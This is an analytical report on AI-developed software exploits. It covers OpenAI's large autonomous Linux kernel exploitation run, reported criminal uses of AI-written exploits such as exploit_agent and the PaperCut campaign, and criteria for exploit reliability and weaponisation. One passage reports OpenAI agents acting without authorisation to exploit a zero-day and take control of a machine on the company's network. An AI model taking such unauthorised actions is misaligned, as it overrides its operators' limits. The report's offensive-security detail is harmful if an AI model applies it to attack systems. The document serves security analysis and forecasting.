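OpenAI calculated the cost per exploit by dividing the total by the number of distinct bugs exploited:

$1,213,430 ÷ 948 ≈ $1,280

OpenAI rounds this down to $1,279. The total includes the code that agents read without finding anything, the 584 candidates they couldn't reproduce, the 776 reproduced bugs that didn't yield a root exploit, and the patches. The average is therefore the price for someone who starts with no bugs. Someone who already has a good bug should pay less.

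A second Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), gives an average cost of $359 for developing a successful exploit. Even if that average applies to all 1,169 exploits, they account for only about $420,000, or 35% of the total. The rest paid for finding and reproducing bugs, for patches, and possibly for failed exploit attempts.

In the Linux run, writing the successful exploits cost less than finding the bugs. That is a big change from March, when Ben Asher and colleagues found that exploiting a Firefox bug cost about ten times as much as finding one. The two targets are very different, and the comparison would be less striking if the $359 leaves out failed attempts. But *Aftershock* (2026), a paper on using Linux kernel fixes to attack Android phones, reports a similar price level, with exploits costing hundreds of dollars each. Its agents started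 from public fixes, so that figure doesn't include discovering the bugs.

OpenAI's figures are all in API credits, the price a customer would pay to use the model, and don't cover the salaries of the people who built the pipeline or reviewed its output. An attacker couldn't simply buy the same run for $1.2 million, because OpenAI restricts access to the model. But an attacker has no use for 948 patches and may need only one exploit.

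### Did a better model or a bigger budget make the difference?

The best comparison is a July run in which GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct privilege escalation bugs for $513,690, or about $3,090 each, according to Radar Digital. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI used the same research harness for both models.

OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October as in July and got 5.7 times as many exploits. At July's cost per exploit, October's budget would have produced about 390. The newer model therefore produced roughly 2.4 times as many exploits per dollar, even though kernel developers had had three more months to fix bugs. This comparison assumes that a larger budget in July would have kept producing exploits at the same rate. If the easiest bugs come first, that assumption overstates what the older model would have produced.

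More exploits per dollar could mean that the model found more bugs, exploited a larger share of them, or both. To tell which, one would have to compare the number of reproduced bugs in the two runs or give both models the same bugs to exploit.

### The June results for Linux and FreeBSD

In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had identified hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel and generated 24 local privilege escalation exploits, plus eight PoCs that leaked kernel addresses. If "hundreds" means at least 200, no more than 12% of the issues became root exploits. In FreeBSD, its researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities and produced seven privilege escalation PoCs, a rate of 21%. (OpenAI calls these PoCs, but by the definitions used here they are exploits.)

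The 12%, 21% and 55% figures have starting points too different to show that the conversion rate more than quadrupled in four months. The Linux figure starts with hundreds of issues that the model had identified, and OpenAI described the 24 exploits as the subset for which it had generated PoCs automatically. Some of the other issues may have been exploitable with more work. The FreeBSD figure starts with vulnerabilities that people had confirmed. October's 55% starts with bugs that agents had reproduced on a running kernel, having already discarded a quarter of their candidates.

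The targets also differ in their defences. FreeBSD ships without kernel address randomisation by default (*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, 2026), which leaves an attacker one less obstacle. On defences alone, FreeBSD should have had a higher conversion rate than Linux, but its rate was less than half of October's, probably more because of the model and the effort than the operating system. With only 34 bugs, two or three more successes would also have changed the rate noticeably.

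OpenAI did not disclose what the June work cost, so we can't adjust its results for budget. OpenAI may have stopped at 24 Linux exploits because the model couldn't write more, or because 24 were enough for an announcement.

### Defences on the test machines

The October exploits had to work on virtual machines running a common Linux distribution with its protections switched on. OpenNET names four of these protections. One randomises the kernel's location in memory. Two are processor features: SMEP stops the kernel from running instructions in an ordinary program's memory, and SMAP stops it from using data there unless kernel code explicitly allows it. The fourth, HARDENED_USERCOPY, checks that data copied between the kernel and a program stays within the bounds of the kernel object involved.

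These conditions are realistic and considerably harder than those in the main ExploitGym experiment, which had the mitigations off. The list doesn't include control-flow integrity or memory tagging. OpenAI attributes ten or more new exploitation techniques to the agents, and five of them are data-only, meaning they don't divert the kernel's flow of instructions, so control-flow integrity might have made less difference than one would expect. OpenAI found the new techniques in a sample of the exploits, and Radar Digital reports that the outside experts it consulted hadn't known of them either.

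Far fewer exploits worked in Google's kernelCTF, a contest that rewards people for exploiting Linux in a hardened environment, where an attacker can reach less of the kernel. OpenNET reports that 21 of the root exploits and 25 of the information leaks worked there. The 21 root exploits are 2% of the 948 total and 1% of the reproduced bugs.

An exploit can fail in that environment because a defence blocks it or because the vulnerable code is missing or out of reach. The drop from 948 to 21 includes both kinds of failure. The drop would also overstate the protection if the agents ran exploits written for an ordinary desktop without adapting them. Still, contestants had demonstrated only 26 root exploits there in all of 2026, so 21 from one run is remarkable. Contest entries don't show everything people can do, since experts may have better uses for their exploits.

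OpenNET also compares the cost of $1,280 per exploit with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN contests pay for an exploit of this kind. The prizes are 16 to 55 times as high, but they partly reflect scarcity, and 948 exploits would not all sell for that much. Dividing the cost of the run by the 21 exploits that worked in the hardened environment gives about $58,000 each, which is within the prize range. This overestimates the cost of such exploits, because most of the money was spent on bugs that are exploitable only on less restricted systems.

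OpenAI describes its pipeline as autonomous, so its 21 working exploits in the kernelCTF environment suggest that the best models could already exploit at least some bugs in a hardened kernel without expert help. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* concludes instead that complex bugs in such a kernel still need human expertise at critical steps. It describes an attempt to exploit a bug for the same contest with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent tried well-known techniques but couldn't tell beforehand which ones suited the bug. A human expert explained how the kernel was grouping objects in memory and suggested a suitable technique, and the resulting exploit won.

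One incident shows why people need to check how an exploit succeeded. An agent was trying to exploit a suspected kernel bug, but its attempts kept crashing. It traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the software emulating the test machine, and reported that flaw instead. An agent at the next stage then wrote an exploit for it. The QEMU bug was real, but the exploit wouldn't work on a computer that isn't running QEMU. This single case hardly affects the total of 948.

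### Local access on one distribution

All 948 exploits require an account on the machine or some other way of running a program there. To get in remotely, an attacker would first need a stolen password, a malicious app or a flaw in internet-facing software, and could then use one of these exploits to take over the machine. That makes them valuable as the last part of an exploit chain, but the run didn't test the earlier parts. The exploits might also fail from inside a strict sandbox.

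The count doesn't give a success rate over repeated attempts or across kernel versions either. Two of the agents' new techniques arrange the kernel's memory to make exploits more reliable, but an exploit that is reliable on one build can fail on the next. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* describes a privilege escalation exploit for CentOS Stream 9 that Lee Jia Jie of the security company Star Labs developed with AI assistance. The exploit requires particular kernel components and contains hard-coded offsets, which are distances between pieces of kernel code. Those distances can change with each kernel build, so an attacker has to find the right ones for each target.

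According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and had backed each one with evidence and a test that others can repeat. This figure counts bugs rather than exploits, and the 55% from Linux shouldn't be applied to it because browser bugs face different defences, including a sandbox.

### How maintainers responded

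OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 bugs, but most of the patches had not reached the kernel when the company published its report. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, could suggest that they had. After OpenAI had spent ten days running the system and analysing the results, 61 of the bugs had fixes in the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing another 299. These figures include bugs that other people had found or fixed independently. OpenAI had sent maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious bugs.

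An accepted fix is good evidence that a bug is real, but weaker evidence that it is exploitable, because maintainers can fix a flaw without trying the exploit. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's own patch was good, since someone else may have written the accepted one. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a November review, found that the evidence for patching was also weaker across the field. Independent parties had confirmed the best results in discovery and validation, but the best patching results rested on reports that others could check.

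The agents reproduced all 1,724 vulnerabilities within 30 hours. People can't review that many reports nearly as fast, and maintainers were already busy. Monthly vulnerability disclosures across all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures cited by The Hacker News. Publishing a fix also carries some risk, so *Aftershock* recommends that phone makers treat every public kernel fix as an immediate signal that exploits may follow.

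### Has the gap closed?

On an ordinary Linux desktop, the gap between discovery and exploitation has mostly closed for bugs that a logged-in user can reach. With standard defences on, the agents turned more than half of the bugs they could reproduce into root exploits. Some of the others probably can't give anyone root access, so the agents may have exploited well over half of the bugs that can. Exploitation cost less than the rest of the work. The result is more impressive because, until recently, the kernel had been the hardest of ExploitGym's three kinds of target for the leading models.

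The main argument against this conclusion is that the agents chose the bugs. They searched the most promising 7% of the kernel, and a system good at recognising exploitable flaws will have a high conversion rate partly because it ignores the others. This selection weakens the 55% as an estimate for Linux bugs in general, but it matters much less to an attacker, who would choose bugs in the same way. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, where researchers chose the bugs, although most of those are outside the kernel.

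The results from the hardened environment are a better reason for caution. The run exploited 55% of its reproduced bugs on a normal desktop, but had working root exploits for only about 1% of them in the hardened environment. Defenders who can remove unneeded kernel components and restrict the rest can still keep attackers from reaching most of these bugs. But the remaining 21 exploits are more than an attacker needs, and a pipeline that searched only the code still reachable in that environment might find more.

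## What is publicly known of AI-written exploits in real attacks?

OpenAI's agents attacked virtual machines that the company had set up for testing. Public reports of AI-written exploits in real attacks are much rarer, and the targets are easier, mostly web applications and business servers. The reports are vague about how often the exploits worked.

### A zero-day for a two-factor login

On May 11, 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a plan by prominent cybercriminals to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit was a script that bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to a password. Attackers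 still needed a valid username and password.

The flaw was a logic bug, so memory defences did not stop it. A developer had hard-coded an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the tool's two-factor rule. Google points out that fuzzers and code scanners are poor at finding such flaws, while language models are increasingly able to compare what a developer intended with what the code does. Logic bugs usually take little work to exploit, so the case provides little evidence about whether criminals can use AI for the harder exploitation that ExploitGym tests.

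Based on the code's structure and content, Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script had tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus and textbook formatting, all typical of language models. It also included an invented CVSS score, a rating of a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score is probably the strongest evidence of AI use, because a criminal has no obvious reason to make up an official-looking rating for a flaw that nobody else knows about.

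This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code, and the script would have looked much the same. Google may have had other evidence that it did not publish.

Jungco (2026), in *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit*, notes that Google did not identify the vendor, the tool or the criminals. Google also didn't name the AI model. It said only that it did not believe the criminals had used its own, Gemini. Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution.

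It is also unclear whether the exploit ever worked on a victim. Google wrote that its discovery of the plan "may have prevented its use". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use. The vendor has since patched the flaw.

Some databases count the case as an incident anyway. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies it as an "AI Incident" and not just a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation. Incident counts based on that monitor would therefore include an attack that may never have taken place.

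Google also observed APT45, a North Korean government-backed group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI to analyse known vulnerabilities and validate what Google calls proof-of-concept (PoC) exploits. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. It does not link any of them to a particular attack, so the prompts are evidence that the group was trying to build exploits, but not that it used them.

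### exploit_agent

In November, Google described an operation that needed much less human involvement. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The program used several language models, some hosted locally, to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it automatically.

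In September, Google had said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline like this against real targets. The change may partly reflect when Google found the server, since the operator could have been running the program for some time before that.

Google inferred from victim data on the server that the operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker developed or ran the program. One is a setup instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a chatbot's instruction to its user. An AI model may therefore have written part of exploit_agent.

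Neither Riley nor Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports how many attacks exploit_agent attempted or how many succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, which shows that the operator broke into some systems. It also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a website remotely, so the operator may have broken in without using exploit_agent's exploits.

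Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further, telling Information Age that this was the first threat actor Google had identified using language models to automate everything from finding the vulnerability to gaining unauthorised access. Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, described the same discovery more cautiously, as a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in". Vanderlee works for the group that examined the server, so her account is good evidence that at least some of the automated attacks worked. No count is public, however, so people outside Google can't tell how many websites exploit_agent broke into.

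The program's task was also fairly easy. Each patch indicated roughly where the flaw was, and the exploit only had to work on websites that had not yet installed the patch. Mythos Preview had already turned Windows kernel patches into exploits in Anthropic's laboratory tests. That is harder, because attacks on web applications seldom have to deal with the memory defences that protect a kernel. But exploit_agent was new in that a criminal had apparently automated the entire process and used it against real victims.

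### PaperCut and other attacks involving AI

The largest known campaign with suspected AI-written exploits targeted PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers. In late August, attackers chained two flaws in PaperCut's servers while both were zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise began tracking a separate campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. At one organisation, the attackers gained control of an administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

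Riley reports that the attackers in this later campaign are thought to have used language models to build their exploits. This is plausible because the flaws were n-days by then, and defenders had already shown that a model could exploit them quickly. But the suspicion concerns only the second wave, and humans could have carried out the original zero-day attacks without AI. Information Age adds that the attackers also used models to test known vulnerabilities and draw up lists of targets, so AI may have contributed as much to the campaign's size as to its exploits.

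In other cases, AI has run parts of an attack without necessarily writing an exploit. Attackers have used open-source AI tools built for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Riley says one group used such a tool during an intrusion at a US aerospace organisation, and another group used one to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. These tools can run exploits that people wrote years ago.

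Some reports give even less evidence. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes attackers who exploited a flaw called PHP2Shell and obtained password data from a European government entity, "with signs of agentic AI use". An agent might have written the exploit, or it might only have searched the system after the attackers got in with an exploit written by someone else.

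### Growth in disclosures and in exploitation

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities avoid this problem because they don't depend on knowing who wrote each exploit. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, covers both disclosure and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The table converts those totals to monthly averages. It also includes the security company Rapid7's count of exploited vulnerabilities that were newly disclosed and had a severity of at least 7 out of 10.

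| Count | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures per month (Google) | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | 2.1 times |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month (Google) | 10.6 on average in 2025 | 17.6 on average in January–August 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Exploited serious new vulnerabilities per year (Rapid7) | 71 in 2024 | 146 in 2025 | 2.1 times |

The first two rows don't show that exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure, because the disclosure figures compare two months of the same year, while the exploitation figures compare averages for two different years. The 2026 exploitation total may also rise, since attackers had little time to exploit the flaws disclosed in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%. A different baseline,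 such as the same eight months of 2025, could explain the higher figure.

Exploited vulnerabilities are still a tiny fraction of those disclosed. According to Greig, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 67,000 new vulnerability records in 2026 by late September. Google's 141 exploited vulnerabilities are about 0.2% of that. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because Google counts only exploitation that someone noticed.

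Google concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The evidence on discovery is stronger, because researchers often disclose that an AI system found a bug, while attackers rarely disclose that one wrote an exploit. Google attributes the rise in exploitation to faster use of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. It calls it only "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for turning patches and public proof-of-concept code into exploits than for discovering new flaws.

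A rise in disclosures could also explain the increase. If disclosures double and attackers keep exploiting the same share of them, the number of exploited vulnerabilities doubles too, even if people still write every exploit. Rapid7's count doubled in 2025, before the most capable models of 2026 existed, so those models can't have caused all of the growth.

AI discovery can lead to attacks without AI-written exploits. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI autonomously found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure in February, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within the week. Greig does not report that any of the six used AI to write an exploit, but AI still helped them indirectly, because they learned of the flaw from the disclosure.

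Google also found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Mascellino, 2026). The difference may come from the targets researchers choose for their agents.

### Hardened browsers, phones and operating systems

No attack publicly described by early December 2026 clearly involved an AI-written exploit for a hardened browser, phone or operating system. The successes against such targets described in earlier sections, including Calif's iPhone jailbreak and Anthropic's one-click attack on Chrome, were research.

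The nearest case to an attack on an operating system came from OpenAI's own agents. In July 2026, acting without authorisation, they exploited a zero-day in a server product and separately adapted a public exploit for a known Linux kernel flaw to take full control of a machine on the company's network, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*. Adapting a public exploit takes much less work than writing one for a new flaw.

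On phones, the nearest case to an AI-written exploit is PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program. Google found that it sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which returns instructions for where to tap and swipe. PROMPTSPY uses the model to operate the phone through its normal interface, and Google does not describe the model writing an Android exploit.

Attackers exploit hardened targets. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, according to the security training organisation SANS. The news site CyberInsider reports that 39 were in operating systems and fewer than 10% in browsers. One of the more recent attacks of this kind could have used an AI-written exploit without anyone but the attackers knowing.

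### Why the evidence is scarce

Because attackers hide their methods, much of the best evidence comes from their mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. The security company VULONE learned of another operation the same way, and its *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes an operator who ran 66 AI-driven intrusions over sixteen days and reached 48 systems. Operators who secure their servers are less likely to appear in such reports, and they may also be the most capable of attacking hardened targets.

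Even when investigators recover an exploit, the code rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote it. The criminals in the May case left comments and an invented severity score in theirs, but a more careful group could have removed both. A person may also write an exploit and have a model tidy it up, which can mislead investigators into thinking the model wrote it. Investigators often have only network traffic, which can show how an exploit behaved but not who wrote it.

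A company that provides an AI model can read suspicious prompts but may never learn whether the resulting exploit worked. Investigators of a break-in can find evidence that an exploit worked, but they may not see the prompts used to write it. Google draws on Gemini's records, its own research and its work for organisations that have been attacked. Attackers who run models on their own machines, as exploit_agent's operator did for some of its models, leave no prompts with a provider.

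Defenders also have good reasons to withhold details. Naming a vulnerable product before its users have installed the patch would help other attackers, and victims often want to keep a break-in private. But without those details, outsiders cannot judge how difficult an exploit was or whether AI wrote the difficult part.

AI laboratories and security companies decide what to publish about attacks that use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in which AI agents reportedly did 80–90% of the work. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* called the account useful but said the attack would have been easier to compare with others if Anthropic had mapped it to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The 80–90% figure also doesn't show how much of the exploit writing the agents did.

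Publishers can also have commercial interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) pairs the November findings with an advertisement for Google's own AI security product. That is a reason to want the number of successful attacks before accepting the claim in the title of Google's report that criminals have crossed a "significant threshold", though not a reason to doubt that exploit_agent exists.

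### What the absence of evidence can show

How much the silence about hardened targets tells us depends on how likely investigators would be to recognise an AI-written exploit. Suppose that attackers use 39 operating-system zero-days in a year, as they did in 2025, and that AI writes the exploits for a fifth of them. (The fifth is invented, as are the recognition rates below.) If investigators recognise and report AI authorship in one case in twenty, each zero-day has a 1% chance of becoming a known AI case. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

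0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68

If investigators recognise AI authorship half the time, each zero-day has a 10% chance instead, and the chance of hearing nothing falls to

0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.02

A year without reports of AI-written exploits would be strong evidence against AI use on that scale only if detection were good, since with poor detection we would expect no reports anyway. The actual detection rate is unknown, but it is probably closer to one in twenty than to a half, because recovered code reveals so little about whether AI wrote it.

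The lack of public cases is evidence against widespread criminal use of AI-written exploits, but hardly any evidence against covert use by governments. If criminals were using AI-written browser exploits against millions of people, many companies would be investigating the attacks, and at least one would probably have found signs of AI. A government that used such an exploit against five people could easily escape notice.

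It is also weak evidence about what AI can do. Attackers may leave hardened targets alone because easier ones are available. For example, a criminal who can get in through an unpatched print server doesn't need a browser exploit, even if AI could easily write one. Greig reports that attackers still concentrate on business services exposed to the internet and on devices at the edge of a company's network.

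John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says in IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". That is probably right, but it would be true even of a group that used a chatbot only to translate emails, so we can't infer from it how many threat actors use AI to write exploits.

Some AI-written exploits may also be too recent to have been discovered. Mythos Preview, the first model to exploit hardened V8 bugs regularly in tests, appeared only in April 2026. If AI-written exploits stay secret for even a tenth of the 6.9-year average in the RAND study, or about eight months, most of those that attackers first used in the summer of 2026 would still be unknown in December.

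## When is an exploit reliable, weaponised and aimed at a hardened target?

A forecasting question about AI-written exploits may require the exploit to be reliable or weaponised, or to work against a hardened target. People can read each of these terms strictly or loosely, and the answer may depend on the reading. The question is much easier to resolve if it replaces these terms with tests that would give two people the same result for the same exploit.

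### Reliable under what conditions?

If a researcher runs a Linux kernel exploit ten times without restarting the machine, every run faces the same kernel location in memory, because that location changes only at a restart. An exploit that works only at some locations could therefore succeed all ten times and still fail after a restart. Restarting before each run avoids this problem. The researcher should also vary which other programs are running, because they change what is next to the memory that the exploit corrupts.

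A success rate also depends on the software versions it covers. Suppose an exploit works 95% of the time on one build of a program and never on any other, and 40% of the intended victims have that build. (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.) Its reliability against a randomly chosen victim is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. An attacker who can check a victim's version beforehand cares more about the 95%, while one who attacks everybody at once cares more about the 38%.

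Testers can also make an exploit look more reliable by doing part of its work. An older version of the rules for Google's kernelCTF contest offered a $10,000 bonus for exploits that succeeded in at least 90% of runs. An exploit couldn't earn the bonus if the organisers had to give it the kernel's memory address.

An exploit chain is usually less reliable than its parts. If a chain has three stages that each work 80% of the time, and the stages fail independently, the chance that the whole chain works is

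0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. To reach 90% overall, each stage would have to work about 96.5% of the time. If the stages aren't independent, the result could be anywhere from 40%, when no two stages ever fail in the same attempt, to 80%, when all three always fail together. It is therefore better to test the complete chain than to multiply the results for each stage.

Whether a 51% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt does no harm and the attacker can make three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.488³, or about 88%. If the first failure crashes the machine and alerts its owner, the attacker may get no second attempt, which would leave the chance at 51%. If a question doesn't mention retries, only first attempts should count.

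### How many successes are enough?

An exploit that works ten times out of ten may still fail fairly often. If its true reliability is *r*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *r*¹⁰, which is about 5% for *r* = 0.74. Ten successes out of ten therefore give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 74% on the exploit's reliability, while three out of three give a lower bound of only 37%.

Exploit contests set their own minimum success rates. Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* reported that v8CTF, Google's contest for V8 exploits, launched in 2023 and required exploits to succeed at least 80% of the time, with an average running time under five minutes. The older kernelCTF rules accepted 70% on a target with experimental mitigations, one of which randomised how the kernel allocates memory. A lower success rate against a harder target can be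 the greater achievement, so it makes sense to set a separate minimum for each target.

The table gives the number of independent trials needed to show each level of reliability with 95% confidence.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed if all succeed | Trials needed if one fails | Where a contest has used this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 14 | kernelCTF, target with experimental mitigations |
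| 80% | 14 | 22 | v8CTF |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | kernelCTF, stability bonus |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | – |

These numbers are valid only if the testers decide on the number of trials in advance and count every one. The kernelCTF rules allowed "a sane amount of re-runs" in the automated check for the 90% bonus. Suppose a check requires nine successes in ten runs. An exploit with a true reliability of 80% would pass a single check 38% of the time, but it would pass at least one of three checks 76% of the time.

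ExploitBench has a similar weakness. Lee and Brumley give credit only if an exploit passes three rounds with different memory layouts. They say this rule deliberately gives unreliable exploits too little credit. An exploit that works half the time would pass all three rounds one time in eight. But agents may submit their work as often as they like and keep any credit they earn, so with ten submissions the same exploit would pass at least once about 74% of the time. Repeated submissions therefore make a pass weaker evidence of reliability.

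The reliability of an exploit is also different from the reliability of the AI system that wrote it. On the median bug it exploited in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview succeeded in two of three runs. This means that the model usually managed to write an exploit, not that its exploits worked two times out of three. An attacker can rerun the model until it produces a good exploit without the victim seeing the failed attempts, but failures of the finished exploit happen on the victim's machine.

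### CVE-2023-6702

ExploitBench includes CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8. Cheng and colleagues describe the publicly known exploits for it as probabilistic and Mythos Preview's as "near-deterministic", meaning that it leaves very little to chance. They explain that reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt, and that it is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

An unreliable exploit can also expose the vulnerability it uses. Suppose an attacker uses a zero-day once against each of 50 people, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading investigators to the flaw. If the exploit works 60% of the time, the attacker can expect 20 failures, which leave about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the flaw stays secret. If it works 98% of the time, the attacker can expect one failure, which leaves a 95% chance. The exploits in the RAND study had an average life expectancy of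 nearly seven years, so early exposure could deprive the attacker of years of use.

But people may already have had a reliable exploit for this bug. A conference talk, *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, describes a human-written exploit for CVE-2023-6702 that was the second valid entry in v8CTF and had "nearly a 100% success rate". According to the talk, the bug makes V8 confuse a four-byte number with one of its own objects. The speakers thought the bug might have been impossible to exploit before V8 began storing memory addresses in compressed form.

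Both descriptions could be accurate. An exploit can repeat a step that depends on chance until it works, within a single run, so it can be reliable from run to run even though its method is probabilistic. Cheng and colleagues may also have had other public exploits in mind. They don't report the number of trials for Mythos Preview's exploit, so we can't tell whether it works more often than the human one.

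Mythos Preview made an approach work that experts had dismissed as too complex, so the case is better evidence of the model's skill than of a gain in reliability. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, calls the approach "deterministic" rather than "near-deterministic". If a question required a "deterministic" exploit, its answer could depend on that difference in wording. Running the exploit could settle a question that instead required 29 successes in 29 trials.

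### What makes an exploit weaponised?

Lee and Brumley treat reliability and weaponisation as separate tasks and grade neither in full. They take weaponisation to mean turning a demonstration into something an attacker can deploy. The exploit has to do something useful after it gains code execution, avoid detection by security software, and keep the attacker's access. They warn against reading ExploitBench scores as a success rate for real attacks.

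Anthropic's n-day study adds that a real campaign also involves finding targets and delivering the exploit to them. Those steps are part of the wider attack, so a test of the exploit itself should probably exclude them. Otherwise, an excellent exploit could fail because its author hadn't found any targets. Long-term access isn't always necessary either. A thief may need only a minute to copy a file, although a spy may want to stay on a phone for months.

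The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of vulnerabilities, has a standard scale for how far exploits have developed, but the scale's meaning changed between versions. Version 3.1 graded the quality of the available code as unproven, proof of concept, functional or high. VulDB, a vulnerability database, still uses these levels with slightly expanded definitions. It reserves "high" for a professional exploit that has very high reliability, adjustable options and solid error handling, and that an attacker should be able to use without understanding the vulnerability.

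That is close to the ordinary meaning of "weaponised", but it sets no minimum success rate and doesn't specify which defences the exploit has to overcome or whether it has to avoid detection.

Version 4.0 measures what people know about attacks and available code instead. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, defines these levels:

| Level in version 4.0 | What it requires | What it leaves out |
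|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or a tool that simplifies attacks is available publicly or privately | Whether any attack worked |
| Proof-of-Concept | Code is public, with no known attacks or tools of that kind | Whether the code is crude or complete |
| Unreported | No known public code, attacks or tools of that kind | Exploits that their owners keep secret |
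| Not Defined | No reliable information is available | Everything about the exploit |

Under version 4.0, a clumsy, failed attack can move a vulnerability to "Attacked", while one with a complete public exploit, like Copy Fail, stays at "Proof-of-Concept" until someone learns of an attack or a tool that makes attacks easier. FIRST mentions that exploit code may improve until it works consistently, but none of the levels depends on this. The levels are reasonable for defenders deciding what to patch first, because known attacks make patching more urgent, but they are a poor measure of how well an AI system writes exploits.

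The overall severity score is even less suitable. FIRST notes in the version 3.1 specification that organisations typically publish only the base metrics, which describe the vulnerability but not the state of exploit code. Those metrics are also scored as if the attacker has already found the flaw. In version 4.0, if nobody fills in the exploit maturity, the calculation defaults to the worst case, "Attacked". A vulnerability can therefore have a very high score even if nobody has written an exploit for it.

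CVSS addresses reliability and mitigations under attack complexity. In version 3.1, complexity is low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success". Corgea's scoring tool describes it as whether the attacker must defeat defences such as address randomisation. Both describe how hard the vulnerability is to exploit, not how well a particular exploit works.

In a more direct test, someone other than the exploit's author would run it unchanged on machines the author had never seen. The exploit would have to achieve a stated goal, such as reading a protected file. If detection matters, the machines should run ordinary security software. A confirmed successful attack on a real victim could also count, since an attacker has then put the exploit to use, but a report of an attempt should not.

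### Hardened software

A hardened target is current software in its normal configuration with its standard mitigations switched on. Apple's bounty programme has nearly the same requirement, paying the stated reward only for issues that affect the latest publicly available software and hardware in a standard configuration. If an attack needs several exploits, or at most one click from the victim, the report must include the full chain.

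Apple's prices for attacks depend heavily on how far the attack gets. For one that starts with a malicious web page in Safari, Apple lists $10,000 for code execution in the process that handles web content, $300,000 for escaping that process's sandbox, and $1 million for control of the kernel. A headline could describe any of the three as "hacking an iPhone through its browser", so a question about browsers should specify whether the attacker has to escape the sandbox.

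A hardened target isn't always up to date. Under the older kernelCTF rules, the target with experimental mitigations received updates much less often than the main one, so that contestants could attack it with more known bugs. That was a sensible way to test the mitigations, but a success there wouldn't prove that the exploit worked on an up-to-date machine.

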